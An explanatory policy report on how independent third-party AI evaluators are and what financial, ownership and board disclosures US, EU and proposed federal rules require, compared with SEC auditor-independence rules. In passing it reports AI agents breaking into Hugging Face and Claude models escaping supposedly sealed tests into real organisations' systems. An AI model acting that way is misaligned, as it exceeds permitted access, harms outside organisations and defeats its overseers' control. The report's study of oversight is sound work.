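# Disclosure mandates for AI developers and third-party evaluators: the financial, board and governance information needed to verify independence

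## What independence means in AI evaluation

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their own models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and some publish a safety framework, a document setting out which risks they test for and what they will do at each risk level. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. METR, a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers, and Transluce, also a nonprofit, studies behaviour such as deception. OpenAI says it brings in outsiders partly to protect against "self-confirmation", the tendency to find what one hoped to find.

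Testing a model is different from auditing the company that develops it. To test a model, an evaluator gives it tasks and reports what it can do or tends to do, so the result applies to one system at one moment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes auditing as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. The paper says audits should cover the models a company uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions, because a model can do harm without being released to customers. An auditor checks the developer against a stated standard or the developer's own published commitments, and signs a conclusion.

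Little existing work fits that description. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, quotes METR as saying that its first projects with developers were informal and that it had no formal arrangements yet. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer to an audit because it assessed the risk from AI agents working inside four companies, but METR called it a pilot.

### The pledges of September 2026

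Outside evaluation was a specialist subject until the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed tests and into the systems of real organisations. In September Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match the pledge, and both companies then signed a White House accord with similar language. Anthropic acknowledged that standards for the evaluators' access, reporting and funding were still open, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

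Anthropic was the first developer to embed outside evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR staff had begun work there, with other evaluators on more limited terms. A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods (fixed waiting periods before a person may move between evaluator and developer) among its protocols. Two of the four, Apollo Research and Transluce, described their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, collects much of the remaining information. By early December there were at least seven such arrangements.

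| Arrangement | What the evaluator examines | Some of the known terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams; Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require redactions | Reuters |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish | Reuters |
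| Accenture's Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing, among other work | Anthropic pays directly; the two firms already run a joint business group | Tom's Guide |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | A second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on scope | thezvi |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control | Six people for four months; may explain its limits publicly | Apollo Research |
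| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no fee, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Transluce |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, through the models' internals | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish | thezvi |

Not all of these match what the September pledges described. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responded to such complaints by saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. More importantly, thezvi says that none of the four OpenAI projects includes checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. If that is right, none of the four evaluators is acting as an auditor.

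### Independence in fact, independence in appearance

Financial auditing has long distinguished two kinds of independence, and both apply to AI evaluation. An evaluator is independent in fact if it is free from improper influence and reports what its evidence supports, regardless of who objects. It is independent in appearance if it has no ties that would make a reasonable outsider doubt its independence in fact.

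Nobody can directly observe whether an evaluator is independent in fact. An evaluator may be scrupulous even if all its income comes from one developer, while one with no ties to the developer may be timid, careless or inclined to share the assumptions of the engineers it is meant to question. Independence in appearance is easier to assess because it depends on payments, shareholdings and contract clauses, which people can record and check. Disclosure therefore provides direct evidence of independence in appearance, but independence in fact can only be inferred from it.

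There are also two separate claims to test. The first is that the evaluator is independent of the developer. The second is that the people who oversee the developer can act against its commercial interest, for example by holding back a lucrative model. Those people are mainly its directors, especially its independent directors, who under some stated test have no material ties to the company or its management. The evaluator's accounts and contract help test the first claim. To test the second, an outsider needs to know who appoints the directors, what they own and who can remove them.

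Transluce's pilot shows how much the first claim can depend on the second. OpenAI may request redactions from the public report, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report and hears any dispute Transluce raises about access. In this arrangement, the committee is the only reader of the omitted material with any formal distance from management. If its members could not overrule the executives, OpenAI could fail to act on an alarming finding even if Transluce had done honest work.

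### How influence works

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to keep that developer happy. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with bond rating before the 2008 crash, when sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She would have companies and governments pool the money for evaluations instead, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. An evaluator can also come to depend on a developer for other business or for in-kind support, such as free computing credits, model access or seconded staff. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the lab they assess. Accenture would seem to have trouble meeting that standard at Anthropic.

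An owner stands to lose from a bad finding about the company, whether or not anyone applies pressure. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. Stakes held by an evaluator's donors are harder to deal with. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, has published minimum operating conditions called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) objects that these conditions let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A developer may also want to own the evaluator. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

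Career ties can also affect independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) invents a case that he thinks AEF-1 would allow. A man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, leaves the company, and starts an evaluation group with money from his father's charity. His father had the chance to invest in the company early on. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace what he gave away. The case is exaggerated, but each event in it is ordinary. People do move between AI developers and evaluators. The chief executive of Guidelight, one of the groups Bak-Coleman examines, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser.

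Control of access needs no money at all. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new laws on evaluators, told Jefferson Public Radio what she hears from them: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, yet OpenAI approves the staff who may enter and rules on each request for more access. (Transluce says it will publish what it asked for and what it got, which should help a reader judge how much this mattered.)

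The last channel is editorial control, the power to decide what an evaluation report says and whether it is published. This control can be partial. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Why "we have no conflicts" is not enough

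An evaluator can truthfully say that it received no revenue from AI developers as organisations without disclosing donations from their employees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports both. In 2025, Transluce received no revenue from AI developers as organisations, but 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations.

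It is debatable whether the 38% from developers' staff creates a conflict of interest. The gifts came without conditions, and an employee is not the employer. But much of an employee's wealth may be in the employer's shares, in which case a finding that hurt the company would also hurt the donor. Readers can only assess this if they see income broken down by where donors work. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, so "no developer funding" would mean different things at the two organisations.

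To check an evaluator's claim to be independent, outsiders would need at least a list of its income that traces each payment past the immediate payer (a practice called look-through), a record of what its staff and major donors own, its contract with the developer, and the recent and pending jobs of the people who wrote the evaluation report. They have none of this unless someone publishes it or files it with a regulator.

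### The case for a mandate

Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant evaluators deep access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that public information seldom shows whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. Their proposed remedies include mandatory disclosure of financial relationships. Several of them work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and stand to gain from a bigger market for audits, but the disclosure rule would bind them as well.

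An evaluator's ties to the developer matter more when the evidence is kept secret. Some of what an evaluator sees could help a malicious actor or a competitor, so a public report will often give the conclusion without the evidence behind it. Readers then have to judge the conclusion largely by who reached it and under what terms.

Economists argue that voluntary disclosure ought to work through a process they call unravelling. Suppose that four evaluators draw 0, 20, 40 and 60% of their income from developers. If none of them publishes its share, a sensible reader assumes the average, 30%, so the first two gain by publishing. The average of the remaining two is 50%, so the third gains by publishing its 40%. Only the fourth is then silent, and readers can infer that its share is the highest.

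The argument assumes that readers know each evaluator has such a figure, can trust the figures they see, and agree on what counts. These conditions seem poorly met in AI evaluation. Transluce's own share could be 0 or 38% depending on whether gifts from employees count, and some other number if free computing counts. Many readers also cannot tell whether a silent evaluator has an embarrassing figure or never thought to publish one. An evaluator therefore risks little by staying silent, whereas publishing gives critics a number to quote. The disclosures that do appear are a selection, and they support few conclusions about the evaluators that published nothing.

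A mandate could set the definitions, the period covered and the list of who must disclose, without which disclosures are hard to compare. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that Goodfire's promised "deep access" has no stated meaning and that OpenAI set different terms for each assessor. (The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Different terms may be sensible for different projects, but readers who want to know which evaluator had more freedom have to piece the answer together from announcements that each party wrote in its own way.

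### The case for starting with competence

Some would argue that evaluation mainly lacks skill and access, and that a strict rule about ties would shrink a field that is already tiny. The Hugging Face investigation supports this view. According to Mother Jones, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site in all. They reported having to hand much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers. Another month might have helped them a lot, but cleaner finances would not have helped at all. Apollo Research comes to its pilot after several joint projects with OpenAI on the same kind of misbehaviour, which both tie it to the company and qualify it for the work.

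Legal duties also have drawbacks. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations that undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law tend to do the minimum, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. The group's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

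Most of this is an argument against strict eligibility rules, not against disclosure. A ban on former employees would shrink a small pool of people. A duty to list them would exclude nobody, though it would take up some staff time at a small nonprofit. The worry about minimal compliance is more serious, since a company can also do the minimum on a disclosure form. Access cannot substitute for independence, because the developer grants it, and an evaluator with better access has more to lose by annoying the developer.

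## What laws and standards require to be disclosed today

The law requires very little of this information to be disclosed to outsiders, and most of the rules that would require more are not yet in force. California's SB 53 already applies to frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and on the same day Illinois begins to require developers to tell the state who owns them. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California will regulate AI auditors from 2029. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than any of these on evaluators' funding, but Congress has not passed it.

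Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor but does not register or license auditors. California is setting up both a register and an official designation, but neither SB 53 nor the new laws require a frontier developer to hire anyone who is registered or designated.

### California's SB 53 and the laws that followed it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and describe how they use third parties to assess those risks. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, they must publish a report that includes "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

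A developer could satisfy that last duty in one sentence, without naming the evaluators, stating what it paid them or saying whether they were free to publish. The framework must also describe the internal governance practices that make sure staff follow it, but a company can do this without naming any of its directors.

California's SB 53 does not require developers to file ownership information or undergo an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act follows it closely but also requires developers to file ownership information with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 includes the framework rules and the ownership filing, and adds an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026).

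### The Illinois audit and the "financial interest" ban

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers, from 1 January 2028, to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and model reports. The auditor must have relevant expertise and gets access to unredacted material, though the developer may require the auditor to review it on site or restrict note-taking. The developer may pay the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result.

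The main safeguard for independence is a single sentence that forbids a developer from retaining an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other. OpenAI, for example, could not retain an auditor that owned shares in OpenAI or a firm that OpenAI owned. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, as it reportedly considered doing, Goodfire could not have audited OpenAI.

The Act never defines the term. (It does define "property", as tangible or intangible property.) An audit fee presumably does not count, because the next sentence allows payment. Beyond that, at least two readings seem possible:

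- On a narrow reading, a financial interest means ownership, and perhaps a loan. Accenture could then audit Anthropic despite the joint business group the two firms run, provided that neither held a stake in the other.
- On a wide reading, it means anything that ties one party's income to the other's fortunes. That would probably rule Accenture out. It might also rule out a nonprofit that relied on a developer's free computing credits.

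Neither reading deals well with donors, because gifts from developers' employees, like those Transluce receives, don't give the evaluator or the developer a stake in the other. Bak-Coleman's objection to AEF-1 on this point also seems to apply to the Illinois Act.

The ban is also written in the present tense, so a firm that sold its shares in a developer last week no longer "has" an interest. The Act sets no cooling-off period for people either, and someone could leave a developer and join the team auditing it the next day.

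The legislature had some time to notice the gap, because the same wording appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May. The audit provisions passed into law unchanged.

A different rule covers shares that individual auditors own. The audit report must list the personnel involved, state any conflicts of interest they have and describe the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts. So an employee who owns stock in the developer could apparently work on the audit, as long as the report disclosed the holding. This is the strongest disclosure rule on evaluators in any of the enacted laws, and it puts names and conflicts in the same document as the audit's conclusion.

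However, the rule covers only the conflicts of individuals, not those of the organisation. Suppose an audit firm earns ten times its audit fee by selling security advice to the same developer. The report would have to describe the firm's procedures for handling conflicts, but the Act does not require it to mention the security contract. Readers cannot tell whether a developer has obeyed the ban without knowing what other business the two parties do, and the developer makes the first judgement about what the ban covers. The drafters may have thought the ban made disclosing this business unnecessary.

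Enforcement is also uncertain. A developer that fails to obtain the required independent audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. The Act's penalty section sets no separate penalty for hiring an auditor with a forbidden interest. The state attorney general would probably have to argue that the firm's audit was not the independent audit the Act requires, and a court would have to decide what counts as a financial interest.

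The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban could cover a false claim that independent outsiders had checked a model, but without a definition of independence, a vague claim would be hard to prove false.

### Who gets to read the Illinois report

The developer must publish the audit report, with a high-level summary, within 30 days of receiving it, so the list of personnel and their conflicts should become public. But the developer may itself redact material to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify what it removes. None of these grounds obviously covers an auditor's shareholding, though a privacy law might cover some personal details, and a developer could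 try to call the terms of a relationship a trade secret.

The audit provisions give state officials no right to see more than the public does. The developer sends the redacted report to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act. If they ask for access to the report, they get it "with redactions". Elsewhere the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in officials' possession from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to hold some. But the Act gives officials no clear power to demand one. Investigators could presumably obtain the full text in a lawsuit, but they would need a reason to sue before seeing it.

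### The Illinois ownership filing

Under section 18 of the Illinois Act, from 1 January 2027 no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held developer must also list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is whoever enjoys the benefits of the shares, regardless of whose name is on them. The developer must renew the statement annually, or sooner if something material changes.

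For a publicly traded company, the threshold rises to 50%. Few large listed companies have a majority owner, so their lists may be empty. A private developer that went public would have less to disclose to Illinois, although securities law would require other disclosures.

The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees. Not filing for a full year would cost $365,000 in penalties, less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company the rule covers. Most developers will probably file anyway, since the form is short and openly defying a state agency looks bad, so late or careless updates are a more realistic risk.

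It is not entirely clear who may read these statements. The agency must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but it does not have to publish the owners' names. The Act's list of records exempt from public-records requests does not include the statements, so a journalist might get them through such a request, unless one of the state's general exemptions applies.

Even a complete filing would omit most of a developer's finances, including revenue, large customers, lenders and investors below the threshold. It would also omit the board. The Act mentions directors only to require that they receive quarterly reports of employees' safety concerns.

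### California's register of auditors

California enacted two laws about evaluators on 9 September 2026. The first requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the text, under which an auditor must supply:

- its business name and contact details;
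- the California laws under which it conducts audits;
- any relevant certifications or accreditations;
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words;
- its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate or reliable.

The agency publishes all of this on its website, except for trade secrets in the operating procedure. None of it concerns income, owners or clients. A reader could learn from the register which international standard an auditor follows, but not whether the auditor has only one client or is half-owned by a developer's founder.

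AB 1405's rules on independence are in some respects better than those in Illinois. An auditor must turn down an audit if it has any tie to the company, including a business one, that a reasonable person would expect to compromise its independence. This clearly covers commercial ties such as Accenture's, although someone would still have to judge whether a particular tie was serious enough. An auditor also may not review its own work, or assign to an audit anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

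The rule on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit became weaker as the bill went through. An earlier version barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law only forbids individuals to seek, negotiate or accept one while they are participating in the audit, so they could open talks the day after finishing.

Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's code and attestation standards. This spares them from two overlapping sets of rules, but firms on the register will work under different tests of independence. Auditors do not have to state their ties under either test on the registration form.

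The agency mainly learns of violations from complaints, and people can complain only if they know about the tie. The register will not show it. The audit report might not either, because it does not have to list conflicts, and the auditor does not have to give it to anyone except the audited company. The auditor's own employees are the most likely to report a tie, and the law protects them from retaliation. The agency can write regulations and additional independence standards, so it could conceivably add some disclosure duties before 2029.

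Many of the arrangements developers announced in late 2026 may never come under this law, which covers audits that assess controls "necessary for compliance with state law". Apollo Research's study of whether OpenAI's models try to subvert control is hard to describe in those terms. An audit of whether a developer followed the framework that SB 53 requires would fit much better.

California's Executive Order N-9-26, which set 16 November 2026 as the due date for recommendations, also covers the auditor registry. The order could make the registry open earlier, because the statute sets only a latest opening date, but it could not change the start date of the statute's ban on unregistered auditors, which is 1 January 2029.

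### Designated evaluators in California

The second law (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), a mark of expertise in assessing AI risks. The Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028. It must consider whether an applicant has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses and whether it manages conflicts of interest well enough to keep financial relationships from affecting its judgement. An IVO may charge the company reasonable market rates, but the fee may not depend on the findings.

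The first of those criteria does not mention financial dependence. An organisation that took nearly all its income from one developer could argue that it still ran itself and that its conflict-of-interest policy addressed its reliance on that income. The agency might reject that argument, but the statute does not require it to.

Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report that describes any changes to its governance policies or funding sources that are relevant to its conflicts of interest or independence. These changes are useful only to readers who know the IVO's original policies and funding. The IVO's application would include that information if the agency asked for it, but the law doesn't require the agency to publish applications. An IVO that received 70% of its income from one developer both when the state designated it and a year later would have no change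 to report.

The IVO also initially decides which changes are relevant, and it may redact trade secrets from the report. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation, so it may not appear until 2029. SB 813 does not require anyone to publish these reports, though reports to a legislature often become public.

An earlier version of the bill would have required fuller disclosure to a smaller audience. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version, under which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI systems. Each body would have audited its own board composition, resources, funding sources and representation of civil society every year, and reported the findings to the attorney general. The analysis identified self-auditing by applicants as a weakness and noted that the bill set no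 threshold for independence from the AI industry.

Even so, a yearly account of an evaluator's whole board and funding would have given the attorney general more information than a list of changes. The case for requiring it was also stronger under the earlier version, because certification would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A captured certifier could therefore have left injured people without compensation. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier itself. In the enacted version, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit, and no developer has to engage an IVO. Because the legislature dropped the legal defence along with the self-audit, the loss of the self-audit is somewhat less serious than it first appears.

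### The proposed FRONTIER Act

The most demanding rules on evaluators' finances are in a U.S. House of Representatives bill, Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). Its text, dated 22 July 2026, would require two separate kinds of outside review.

The first is a yearly compliance audit for developers that over three years had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Much of the bill's wording matches Illinois's, including the ban on a "financial interest" in either direction, which is again undefined, and the list of audit personnel and their conflicts. The bill would also require the same ownership filing, with the 5% and 50% thresholds, but with a higher penalty of $10,000 a day. Unlike Illinois, it would require a developer that redacts a published document to send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

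The second review would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to hire a federally licensed IVO to judge whether their safety measures are adequate, not just whether they followed their own framework. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and "funding-transparency", including reports on each IVO's sources of funding and revenue. The rules would also require IVOs to audit their own personnel and leadership, an idea that also appeared in the early version of SB 813.

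These rules aim for independence from the AI industry as a whole, which is a stricter standard than independence from the company under review. An evaluator that received nothing from OpenAI but depended on fees from Google might pass the Illinois test for an audit of OpenAI and still have trouble getting a federal licence.

How much outsiders would learn depends on rules that have not been written. The bill does not say whether an IVO must report what share of its income comes from each developer, or who funds the foundations that give it grants. It also does not require the Under Secretary to publish the funding reports. It exempts assessment reports and supporting materials held by the Under Secretary from federal public-records requests, and it is unclear whether funding reports would count as supporting materials.

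The FRONTIER Act is more specific about editorial control. An IVO would send each assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, which would give the developer less opportunity to have a finding softened. Each report would have to describe any material limit on the IVO's access or scope. The developer would publish a redacted copy within 30 days, and federal or participating state officials could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they thought too broad. The IVO's lead partner would certify that it had no conflicts of interest "as defined by regulations", so regulators would have to write a definition.

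### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places safety duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by following the Act's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories give most information to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. This includes their full safety frameworks and a report on each model, in which they explain their choice of independent outside evaluators or why they used none.

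Each framework update comes with a changelog that gives the date, what changed and why. This is a more orderly record than the American laws require, but the public may never see it, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The code does not require them to disclose an evaluator's total income, its staff's shareholdings or the outside interests of the developer's directors.

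### Voluntary commitments

Six technology companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. These are the right areas to examine for independence, but the accord has no legal force. A signatory that appoints an auditor therefore breaks no law by not disclosing what it pays the auditor, what other business the auditor does with it, or who sits on the committee.

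AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is more relevant because evaluators wrote it to govern their own working conditions. It can bind an evaluator and a developer if they write it into their contract. Evaluators who care about independence are probably the most likely to adopt it, which limits what can be learned from it about other evaluators. It also does not cover a developer's owners, its board or changes to its safety framework, since these are not conditions of an evaluation.

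### The gaps

The table leaves out the accord and AEF-1 because neither is legally binding. "Public" means a developer or agency must publish the information, usually with some redactions. "Regulator-only" means somebody must report it to an authority but no rule requires full publication, even if a public-records request might succeed. The entries for SB 813 depend partly on criteria the state has yet to write, and those for the FRONTIER Act describe what it would require if Congress passed it.

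| Information | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator income | Absent | Absent | Absent | Regulator-only: relevant changes in funding | Absent | Absent | Regulator-only: IVOs' funding and revenue |
| Evaluator staff ties | Public: conflicts of audit personnel | Absent | Absent | Regulator-only: policies on conflicts | Absent | Absent | Public: conflicts of compliance-audit personnel |
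| Evaluator contract terms | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Public: limits on IVOs' access and scope only |
| Developer income and owners | Regulator-only: large owners; income absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Regulator-only: owners; income absent | Absent | Regulator-only: large owners; income absent |
| Developer board ties | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
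| Constraint changes | Public: material framework changes | Public: material framework changes | Absent | Absent | Public: material framework changes | Regulator-only: full changelog | Public: material framework changes |

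## How finance discloses the ties of auditors and rating agencies

Current AI laws require almost no public disclosure of an evaluator's income and contracts. Company auditing has the same conflict of interest, because publicly traded American companies pay the accounting firms that audit them. But US regulators ban many ties between auditors and the companies they audit, and require companies to disclose several others.

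The main rules come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Under Rule 2-01 of the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* (1972), which the agency has amended several times, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. The rule also lists ties that fail this test, such as owning the client's shares or taking a fee that depends on the result. Outsiders can check some of these ties in public documents, starting with what the client paid.

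### The fee table

Before each annual meeting, a company sends its shareholders a proxy statement, which sets out what they will vote on. It normally includes a table of everything the company paid its auditor in the last two years. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, a set of amendments from 2003, divides the payments into four categories:

- **Audit fees** cover the audit itself and work that only the auditor can reasonably do, such as the comfort letters that accompany a sale of securities.
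- **Audit-related fees** cover similar checking work outside the main audit, such as examining the books of a company the client wants to buy.
- **Tax fees** cover tax returns, planning and advice.
- **All other fees** cover the rest.

The company must describe the services in every category except the first. It must also explain how its audit committee, the directors who oversee the auditor, approves such work in advance. Stock exchanges set the independence tests for those directors. The SEC wanted the table in the proxy statement because shareholders use it when they vote on directors and the choice of auditor.

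Enron shows what such a table can reveal. The energy company's proxy statement in spring 2001 was among the first to include auditor fees. It listed $25 million paid to Arthur Andersen for the 2000 audit and $27 million for other work, so readers could see that the auditor earned more from other services than from the audit. About eight months later, in December 2001, Enron went bankrupt after hiding large debts. There is little sign that investors did much with the fee information.

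The table also did not show which services the $27 million had paid for. Andersen later argued that much of it was for tax and other work that auditors commonly do, which the SEC's 2003 categories would have made easier to check. The table did not include expected future fees either. In February 2001 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client, and an internal email about the meeting, which Congress later released, mentioned that fees could reach $100 million a year.

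### Banned work, partners and job moves

The descriptions in the fee table help outsiders look for work that the auditor is forbidden to do. Rule 2-01 bars ten kinds of service, including bookkeeping, valuations, legal services and recruiting executives. Most of the bans follow from a few principles, including that auditors should not check their own work. Andersen had taken over much of Enron's internal audit work, which the rule now forbids auditors to do for their clients. By the same principle, an AI evaluator that designed a developer's safety tests should not later certify that the tests were adequate.

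Some of the bans on auditors would be awkward to apply to AI evaluators. An auditor may not perform any "ongoing monitoring function" for its client, and an embedded evaluator that watched a developer's training runs for months might well be performing one.

Finance also limits and discloses how long the same people can run an audit. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit's quality must leave after five consecutive years and stay away for another five. Other audit partners must leave after seven years and stay away for two. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, requires each firm to name the lead partner in a filing called Form AP. It publishes the filings in a free database, AuditorSearch, so anyone can count a lead partner's years on an audit. Under PCAOB (2015) rules, the form also lists any other accounting firm that did at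 least 5% of the audit hours.

Audit firms must name the engagement partner for audit reports issued since 31 January 2017, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *SEC approves rule on naming audit engagement partner*. They do this on a short form, Form AP. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Fines Four Accounting Firms for Failing to File Form APs* reports that four firms filed theirs only after the PCAOB reprimanded them. Illinois will require more from AI auditors, whose reports must list everyone who worked on the audit and their conflicts of interest.

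Job moves are harder to check. The SEC's cooling-off period applies to anyone who worked more than ten hours on an audit, and to the lead and reviewing partners regardless of hours. If one of them takes a senior financial post at the client too soon, the whole audit firm loses its independence from that client. The required gap is nominally a year but can be nearly two, because the firm must first complete a full annual audit without that person. In the SEC's own example, someone who last worked on an audit in March 2003 could not take such a post before 11 March 2005.

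Annual filings describe executives' recent careers, so an outsider can spot a finance chief who came from the audit firm. But Form AP names only the lead partner, so the outsider often cannot tell whether anyone more junior had worked on that client's audit. A short cooling-off period also misses older ties, such as that of Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, who had left Andersen for Enron ten years before the collapse.

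### Shareholdings that outsiders never see

The strictest parts of Rule 2-01 concern holdings that no public document lists. Members of the audit team, their supervisors and partners in the lead partner's office may not own any shares in the client. The ban also applies to their spouses and dependants. It covers most loans from the client and, if the client is a bank, balances above the insured amount. The client may not invest in the audit firm either. These rules are far more precise than the Illinois Act, which does not define "financial interest".

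Even so, Rule 2-01 would not cover everything in Bak-Coleman's hypothetical case, in which a man gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and then evaluates the company. The rule does not count a sister as "immediate family", so she could keep the shares unless she owned more than 5% of the company or controlled it. The job she offers him would matter only if it was with the company he is evaluating. The largest audit firms must require staff to report employment talks with a client, and must then remove those staff from the audit and review their work. The rule does not address his father's charity, presumably because accounting firms don't depend on donations.

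Rule 2-01 is also fairly lenient about past holdings. A firm with a forbidden shareholding in a new client can comply by selling it before signing the contract or starting work. The Illinois Act's present-tense ban, which seems to allow a sale the week before, is therefore less unusual than it looks.

Audit firms must monitor these ties internally, and PCAOB inspectors can examine their monitoring systems, but the public mostly has to trust that someone has checked. AI evaluation has no equivalent inspectors, so a rule that relied on private records would be weaker there.

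### DeAngelo's argument about dependence

The fee table shows how much a client paid, but not how much the auditor would lose if that client left. The accounting economist Linda DeAngelo explained why this matters in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). A new auditor has to learn the client's business and records, and a client that switches auditors has to pay for that learning again. The existing auditor can therefore charge somewhat more for later audits than they cost to perform. It would lose that future profit if the client left, so the client can use the threat of leaving as leverage.

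An auditor's other clients give it a reason to resist pressure from any one client. If outsiders discover that it concealed a problem, those other clients may leave or insist on lower fees. The auditor's incentive to yield depends on how much profit is tied to the one client compared with what it would lose elsewhere.

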